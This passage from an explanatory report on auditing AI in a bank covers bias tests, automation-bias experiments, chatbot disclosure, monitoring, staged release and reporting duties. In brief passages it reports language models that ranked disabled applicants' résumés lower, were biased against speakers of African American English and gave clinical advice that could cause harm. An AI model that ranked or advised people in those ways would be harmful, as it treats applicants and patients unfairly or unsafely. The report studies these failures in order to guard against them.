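Data on real outcomes show what happened to applicants but not why. An auditor can test whether a particular detail changed the result by submitting paired applications that differ only in that detail, but this does not show what happens to the mix of people who actually apply.

| Problem in the ranking tool | Real pass rates | Paired applications |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers men's names | Visible only if the effect is large or there are many applicants | Visible |
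| It marks down career gaps, which more women have | Visible, but the cause may be unclear | Missed unless testers vary the gaps |
| It marks down women, but the women who apply are better qualified | Can look like equal treatment | Visible |
| It disadvantages a group with few applicants | Too little data | Visible if testers create enough pairs |

Most of the name effects in these experiments are far too small to violate the four-fifths rule. If a tool passes 50% of men and 47% of women, the ratio is 0.94, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The bank would need real outcomes for more than 4,000 men and 4,000 women to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Paired tests need fewer applications because both versions of each application have the same qualifications.

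A hiring tool can pass every name test and still disadvantage women by penalizing career gaps. The bank should use real outcomes to find out which groups do worse, and paired tests to look for the reason. Even with both, it still needs to check whether what the tool rewards predicts good work. A paired test of the tool also does not show whether recruiters follow its advice.

### Disability and accent

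Impact ratios work badly for disability. Few applicants disclose a disability, and Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to examine it. Suppose 12 of the bank's applicants disclose a disability and 2 pass. If each had the same 30% chance of passing as other applicants, 2 or fewer would still pass about a quarter of the time. Combining disabilities also makes little sense, because a blind applicant and one with a stammer face different obstacles. A good group ratio doesn't help an applicant who can't use the application form, and US disability law can protect someone whom a selection method screens out because of a disability, whatever the group's ratio.

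Paired tests can find some discrimination against disabled applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked résumés lower when they listed disability-related awards, even though an award should help an applicant. Instructions to be fair reduced the effect. The bank could run a similar test with résumés that mention, for example, a gap for medical treatment or membership of a deaf sports club. It should also ask disabled people to try the whole application process, since résumé tests won't reveal barriers such as a "submit" button that a screen reader can't find. Applicants need a way to ask for a different form of assessment before the tool rejects them.

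Accent matters if the bank adds recorded interviews or a telephone version of its chatbot. Employers rarely record applicants' accents, so they usually can't calculate a ratio for accent groups. The bank can instead measure how often the software transcribes words incorrectly. The usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. The method still works, although those systems are old.

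The bank could compare the transcripts and scores of people with different accents who read the same interview answers. It needs the scores because a small transcription error can change the meaning. If an applicant says "I have not missed a deadline" and the software drops "not", the transcript is still more than 80% correct. Scores could be biased even with perfect transcripts, since models can react to dialect in written text. In another 2024 study that Keita and colleagues cite, language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Fairness instructions hid the bias only at a surface level.

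## Experiments on human review and disclosure

If the bank's ranking tool prefers men's names, a careful recruiter might correct for it. Lawmakers rely on two safeguards against faulty AI: a person, such as this recruiter, who can overrule the system, and notice to the people it affects. Both depend on how people behave, which researchers can test by randomly deciding who gets AI advice or a notice and comparing the results.

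The main threat to human review is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system didn't flag. A loan officer might reject a good borrower because an AI assistant recommended rejection, or overlook a forged payslip because the assistant didn't flag it.

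The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because this requires establishing what the unbiased decision would have been. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers or by comparing groups.

### How much a reviewer can improve the result

Suppose the loan assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A loan officer catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly reverses 2% of the correct recommendations. The officer corrects 30 errors, misses 20 and turns 19 of the 950 correct recommendations into mistakes. That leaves 39 wrong decisions, or 3.9%. In general:

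share wrong after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *r* is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer reverses. In the example, the officer catches most of the errors but reduces total mistakes by only about a fifth. If a better model cut the assistant's error rate to 3%, the same officer would leave 3.1% of decisions wrong, slightly more than if no one reviewed them.

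This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank might accept more wrongful approvals in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals, or the reverse, so it should count the two separately.

The bank could measure its officers' catch rate by planting errors, such as a misread income, in copies of old applications and mixing those copies into the officers' work. No real applicant's loan should depend on these copies. If the officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 75%.

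### Biased advice in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people recruited online screened job candidates. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

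A participant who ignored the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the white candidates were in the majority. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
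| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the AI recommended only white candidates, participants selected about 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes shifted their choices substantially towards them.

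The design probably made the advice more influential than it would usually be. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie, and participants earned the same $8.65 however well they chose. Most also had little or no hiring experience, though experience made no significant difference in the analysis.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done sums for money or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored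 gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

These professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. They also followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, despite a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants favoured women when they had no AI, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one.

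Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. The two experiments therefore gave different results on how readily people follow AI, probably in part because the professionals had stronger preferences and saw applicants who really differed. But in both, biased advice led to biased choices even though a human made the decision. The bank should not expect its recruiters to cancel out a bias in the ranking tool merely because they sometimes disagree with it.

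### Doctors and faulty advice

Medical trials can measure accuracy more directly, because experts can agree on a correct diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

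Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

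No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show that doctors would have done better by themselves. Part of the gap may also exist because correct advice helped the other group. Still, the trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these doctors from its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

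Review worked better in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the model's responses. The cardiologists caught most of these statements, and doctors using the model made fewer errors overall. They often called the false statements mild, and the model corrected itself when they asked about one. The researchers in Pakistan, by contrast, had deliberately written errors that mattered. The bank's loan officers may similarly catch an absurd income figure but miss one that is wrong but plausible.

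### Lending and benefits decisions

A field experiment with loan evaluators found that people can improve on an accurate algorithm if they overrule it selectively. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu explains that some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing these factors hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but their disagreements were more often right. Evaluators mostly helped when they noticed that the factors didn't fit together. The combined decisions reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals, but evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

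The bank's assistant may not offer the same benefit, since its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. An officer who looks for contradictions in them could correct the explanation and leave the faulty recommendation in place.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, report that loan underwriters in their earlier randomised experiment made better decisions when they received AI signals designed for the purpose, even though the signals omitted some available information.

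In benefits work, the human reviewer may be less accurate than the system. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers at non-profit organisations who help people apply for programmes such as food stamps. Without a chatbot, they answered 49% of questions correctly. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on which version they saw. Caseworkers who get about half the answers wrong on their own can benefit greatly from a good chatbot, but are unlikely to be good at catching its errors.

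*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that risk scores did not significantly improve a judge's decisions, and that the judge did not necessarily overrule the scores in the right cases.

### What reduced over-reliance

The evidence that general training helps is weak. In the Pakistan trial, serious errors remained after 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. In the Washington experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening candidates. Their choices shifted by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

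Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. The researchers gave 72 trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a green, amber or red light based on ratings by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Models from different companies often fail the same questions, so the light may be green when all of them are wrong.

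Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar techniques with 199 people in 2021. Participants least liked the techniques that reduced over-reliance most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to a wrong first opinion. The bank could limit these problems by asking officers to write a short initial judgement only for large or borderline loans. It would need to check that these notes vary from case to case, since an officer in a hurry may type "looks fine" every time.

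Another option is to show evidence and withhold the recommendation. In an experiment in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), over-reliance was 74% when people saw a recommendation and 53% when they saw evidence for and against each possible answer. However, people who saw a recommendation were the least likely to reject the AI when it was right. A bank whose assistant is very accurate could therefore lose more than it gains by hiding the recommendation.

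#### Explanations, time and accountability

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research as showing that AI explanations reduce over-reliance on the AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, an officer can quickly check "monthly income is €3,000" against a payslip, but cannot quickly check "the applicant's industry has a weak outlook".

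The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only a diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

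The study's figures cast doubt on the researchers' claim that the reasoning helped doctors spot errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with the diagnosis alone. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, which may account for some of the gain. The list misled radiologists the most, as they followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of it in 63% to 80% of cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a smaller study, found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of misleading answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

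Experiments don't consistently show that time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. Reviewers still need enough time when they have to read documents, because an officer can't compare three payslips with a summary in 30 seconds.

Accountability can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found less of this bias when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But people may not feel responsible if they have no real choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than overseers who did. A bank that disciplines officers for mistakes but expects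 them to approve 97% of recommendations is unlikely to get careful review.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that might have rejected a biased tool adopts it because a person will check the results. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who had little control over it.

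Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Green wrote about governments, but a bank's board could ask for the same justification and evidence before the bank buys a loan assistant.

Defenders of human review reply that the failures show what happens when organisations set it up badly. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if four conditions hold. For the bank's loan officer, they would mean:

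- the power to change the decision;
- enough information and understanding to judge it;
- enough self-control to act deliberately, which an exhausted officer may lack;
- a real intention to do the job properly.

The cardiology and lending results support this reply, since informed people who made the final decision improved the outcome. But the four conditions are hard to verify from a job description. American legal tests of human involvement focus on knowledge, information and authority. An officer could have all three and still catch only a fifth of the errors.

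Green's criticism holds for rules that require only a human presence, but better-designed review can work, as its defenders argue. Both positions support asking a company for its reviewers' results. EU law avoids one of the dangers Green describes, because adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. A bank that tells its board "a human checks every decision" should also report how many errors those reviewers catch.

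### Telling customers that they face a chatbot

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, from 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a voice chatbot or from human staff. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it followed the same script.

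Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but a bank in the EU can't use this method because customers must know from the start. The size of the effect may also be out of date, since people now have much more experience with AI. And although a lost sale hurts the company, the customer may have been better off without the product.

Disclosure may have different effects with service chatbots. In experiments with imagined service situations, Nika Mozafari and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure reduced trust when the service was important to the customer. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more willing to stay with the company, possibly because people forgive a machine for limitations that would annoy them in an employee.

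Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) studied whether people lose trust in someone who admits using AI for their work. Across 13 experiments, involving professors, analysts and investment funds among others, those who disclosed AI use earned less trust than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But people lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. A loan officer who uses AI to draft a refusal letter therefore has a short-term reason not to disclose it, while the bank has a good reason to require disclosure.

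Telling customers that a person is involved can make them more likely to follow AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more often. The researchers attribute this mainly to the appeal of human involvement, because customers did not seem to expect better advice from the combination. If the banker had merely approved the AI's output, the same appeal would have given customers unjustified confidence.

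These studies mostly measure sales and trust, whereas disclosure laws are meant to let people adjust how much they rely on an answer. If customers trust a chatbot less after a notice and check a large fee before paying it, the notice has worked. A better experiment for the bank would give some customers a wrong answer in a simulated task and measure whether the notice made them more likely to check it.

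People also have to see such a notice. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. Many more people will see a sentence at the top of a chat window than will open a link at the bottom of a loan application.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

People who receive an explanation tend to consider a decision process fairer. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight changed either perception.

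Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several forms of appeal against the removal of social media content. None made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy to users than offering no appeal did. Many users wanted to dispute the rules or the use of automation, which the appeals did not address.

Neither experiment measured whether people with a good case got the decision changed. An explanation could make a refusal feel fair and so discourage a justified complaint. The bank could test its own refusal letters by giving 400 volunteers a fictitious loan file and a refusal. In half the files, the bank would have recorded one debt twice. Some volunteers would get a letter that cites "high debts", and others a letter that lists each debt. The more useful letter would lead more people with the duplicated debt to challenge the decision, without prompting many hopeless challenges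 from the rest.

### What short experiments miss

A loan officer's incentives at work differ from those in most experiments. If an officer overrules a recommended refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can see who made the mistake. If the officer follows a wrong refusal, the bank never learns that the borrower would have repaid. Following the assistant is therefore safer for the officer's career, and the flat payments or small bonuses in an experiment don't reproduce that incentive. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also said that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

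Workload also differs. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, while an officer may have five minutes and a long queue. Green said that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Errors are much more common in experiments than in most real systems. The doctors received faulty advice in half their cases, and the radiologists in 30% of theirs after the first ten. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who handles 20 applications a day would see about one wrong recommendation a day and could easily stop looking for them. If the bank plants too many errors in its own checks, it may overestimate how well its officers catch errors in ordinary work.

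Few experiments follow people who use the same system for months. Over that time, officers might learn where the assistant is weak, lose the habit of reading payslips themselves, or stop using the assistant. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in a controlled trial, but that use tended to decline in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Officers who learn the assistant's weaknesses may have to relearn them when the vendor changes the model, and they will keep checking for the old mistakes unless someone tells them about the change.

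## Monitoring and incident reports from systems in use

Some faults appear only when many people use a system at once. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI tool extensively before giving it to clinicians in January 2025. In live use, the tool slowed down because the model was receiving far more requests at once. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work, and then cut the average response time to under three seconds (Korom, Kiptinness et al., *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

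A bank that deploys a generative AI system can't learn from tests before release what customers will ask later or when the vendor will change the model. To find out, it has to keep records of the system in use and review them regularly.

### What to record and watch

The log for each chatbot answer should contain the question, the passages the document search returned, the versions of the model and instructions, the answer, and any action taken, such as a refund. Without the passages, nobody can tell later whether the search or the model caused a wrong fee. The logs contain personal data, so the bank also needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

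| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Errors that customers notice | A fee quoted too high, which quietly puts customers off |
| Repeated questions and requests for a human | Confusing answers | Wrong answers that sound clear |
| Random answers graded by staff | The overall error rate | Rare faults |
| Fixed test questions, run every night | Changes in the model, instructions or documents | Anything outside the test |
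| Mix of incoming questions or documents | New kinds of cases | Whether the system handles them well |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | Mistakes that people contest | Mistakes that nobody contests |

The signals are more useful together. If the nightly test score drops, something in the system has probably changed. If the score stays the same while the graded answers get worse, customers are probably asking different questions.

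Lenders often measure a change in inputs with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) ln(*a*/*b*)

Here *b* is a category's share in a reference period and *a* is its share now. Suppose 90% of payslips used to come from one domestic employer, 8% from two employers and 2% from abroad, and the shares are now 80%, 10% and 10%. The index is about 0.15, almost all of it due to the foreign payslips. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift. A value of 0.15 is a good reason to check a hundred foreign payslips, though it doesn't show that the loan assistant misreads them.

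Appeal results should also be compared with a review of cases that weren't appealed. Suppose a bank refuses 2,000 loans in a quarter, 60 applicants appeal, and the bank reverses 18 of those refusals, or 30%. It then gives a random 200 of the other 1,940 cases to officers who haven't seen them, and they would reverse 8, or 4%. This suggests about 78 further mistakes, which would make about 5% of all refusals wrong. With a sample of only 200, the true number of further mistakes could easily be half that or almost double. But the bank would have been far off if it had applied the 30% to every refusal, or assumed that only the 18 it reversed were wrong.

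### A monthly sample for the chatbot

Suppose customers ask the chatbot 50,000 fee questions a month, and the bank's limit for serious errors is 1% of answers. Each week, software picks 100 answers at random. An employee compares each answer with the fee schedule in force when the chatbot gave it, and a second employee rechecks every answer marked wrong and a tenth of the others. After four weeks, the bank has 400 graded answers.

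At an error rate of exactly 1%, the bank should expect four serious errors. It could set the alarm at nine, so that chance alone would trigger it in about 2% of months. The table shows how often this alarm would catch a real rise in the error rate, compared with an alarm set at 17 errors in a larger sample.

| True rate of serious errors | Wrong answers above the limit, per month | Alarm with 400 graded | Alarm with 1,000 graded |
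|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 2% | 500 | 41% | 78% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The smaller sample usually detects a tripling of errors within a month but misses a doubling more than half the time. The bank could add up the results from three months and set a second alarm at 20 errors in 1,200 answers. This would catch a doubling 82% of the time, but by then customers would have received about 1,500 extra wrong answers. Grading 600 more answers a month would cost about €800, at two minutes per answer and €40 an hour, and seems well worth it.

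Either sample can easily miss a narrow fault, such as one outdated page in the document store, just as a random test before release can. The nightly test should therefore cover every section of the fee schedule. Refunds are also too rare to appear often in a random sample of conversations, so the bank should sample them separately.

### When to switch the system off

A bank that first discusses switching off its chatbot during a crisis will probably take too long. It should write down beforehand what triggers the decision, who makes it and what customers get instead. For example:

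- After one confirmed disclosure of another customer's data, the duty manager switches off account access immediately, at any hour.
- After nine serious errors in a monthly sample, the chatbot stops quoting amounts and links to the fee schedule until the bank has found the cause.
- If the nightly test falls below 97 correct answers out of 100, staff return to the previous version or, if the vendor has withdrawn it, take over the affected topics.

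These steps deliberately stop short of a complete shutdown. The call centre could hardly absorb more than 1,600 extra fee questions a day, so managers would hesitate to use a rule that offered no other option. The bank should rehearse each step and restart the full service only after the repaired system passes a new test.

### Field studies with a comparison group

Monitoring can show whether errors rose or fell, but finding out whether customers are better off with the system requires a comparison group. Penda's clinics provide one of the best examples of such a comparison.

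Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must open a red warning but can ignore its advice. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, in a study that covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's absolute figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%.

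The physicians rated written notes, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than expected by chance. Random disagreement normally obscures a real difference rather than creating one, but it makes the exact percentages less reliable. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

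The study also shows why a company should monitor what staff do with an AI tool's advice. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, to count the warnings they would have received. At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as those who saw nothing. After Penda fixed the delays, coached clinicians and showed them their own figures, the rate fell to 20% in that group and stayed at 40% in the other. The bank could similarly run a new model version silently alongside the old one for two weeks and compare their answers. It should be careful about scoring loan officers on how often they follow the assistant, because this could encourage them to rely on it too much.

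#### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was still not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

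The trial could reliably detect a drop in failures only if they fell by at least half, so a small benefit remains possible. Notes again improved. An expert panel reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red warnings and judged about 4% of it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An independent safety board could recommend suspending the trial, much as a duty manager could switch off the bank's chatbot.

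The two results are compatible because most patients at such clinics recover even after imperfect treatment. Similarly, the bank's chatbot may give answers that graders score higher without reducing the number of avoidable fees customers pay, so the bank should also measure those fees.

#### Two reviews of the same tool

In 2024, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough notes to assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review of 1,469 cases by a panel of physicians. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

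Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the quality team's standard, 99 clean cases in a row would occur about three times in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers probably counted different things. The panel rated only 37 cases (2.5%) as major concerns, and at that rate a clean audit would occur about 8% of the time. In many of those 37 cases, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. The 67 adopted recommendations are also harder to interpret for this reason, because a clinician could adopt such advice by changing nothing. The bank should therefore have an outsider regrade some answers each year against its written definition of a serious error.

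#### Customer service

In the best-known field study in customer service, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour than colleagues who didn't have it yet. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the quality of the most experienced agents' work declined slightly. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the results don't transfer to a chatbot that answers customers directly. The assistant also used an early model.

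### Staged release in Utah

A company can limit the harm from unknown faults by giving a system more freedom in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

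Finding no errors in 100 patients would rule out error rates above about 3%, using the usual 95% bound, and finding none in 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. These sample sizes are reasonable for mild acne, where most mistakes are easy to reverse, but they are too small to show much about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a severe reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, a group of 500 would probably include no such case.

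A perfect record also seems unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4% of recommendations, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%, and a doctor would have changed about 20 of the prescriptions the system issues in the second stage. A disagreement isn't always an error, since two doctors may prefer different creams. The pilot therefore needs a rule for how many disagreements, and of what kind, should stop it.

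Utah sets such rules in its agreements with companies. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a tool must normally reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter supervision. The office also requires monthly reports and audits the key figures.

Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, shows how much the number of decisions reviewed at each stage matters. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 98% would pass the first stage about 44% of the time, but the second only about 0.5% of the time.

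Pooling results for different drugs can weaken such a test. Utah's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, originally allowed the AI to advance after 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs, so many easy renewals of one drug can't make up for a lack of evidence about another.

Critics want stronger evidence before patients are involved. In April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. TechRepublic cites an analysis in a medical journal that found meaningful safeguards but called for independent evaluation and public results. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules on medical devices, which may apply to Nolla's system. Staging does not answer these objections, but it limits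 how many patients a fault affects before a doctor sees it, provided the reviewing doctors look for faults.

The bank could release refunds the same way, and it has more cases to learn from. Staff might approve the first 300 refunds, review the next 1,500 within a day, and then check 100 a week. If they found no errors in the second stage, the bank could rule out error rates above 0.2%.

### Duties to report incidents

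When monitoring finds something serious, the bank may have to tell others. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

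DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "incident" on its own or require ordinary incidents to be reported. The law firm Hunton lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction. A single misread payslip probably wouldn't qualify as a serious incident, but it could be one if the loan assistant began refusing applicants from one ethnic group after an update, because this may breach discrimination law.

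A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields. These duties concern high-risk systems, so for the bank they start in December 2027 along with the rest. Other rules already apply:

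| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider to authority | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
| GDPR, company to authority | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| EU rules on banks' digital resilience | Major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of learning of it |
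| US bank regulators' rule | Computer incident that seriously disrupts the bank | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| US health privacy rules, provider of care to patients | Breach of unsecured health data | 60 days |

Most of these rules were written for security failures and outages. If a bank's chatbot quoted the wrong fee to 5,000 customers, the error might trigger none of them, but the bank would still owe those customers a correction.

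### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

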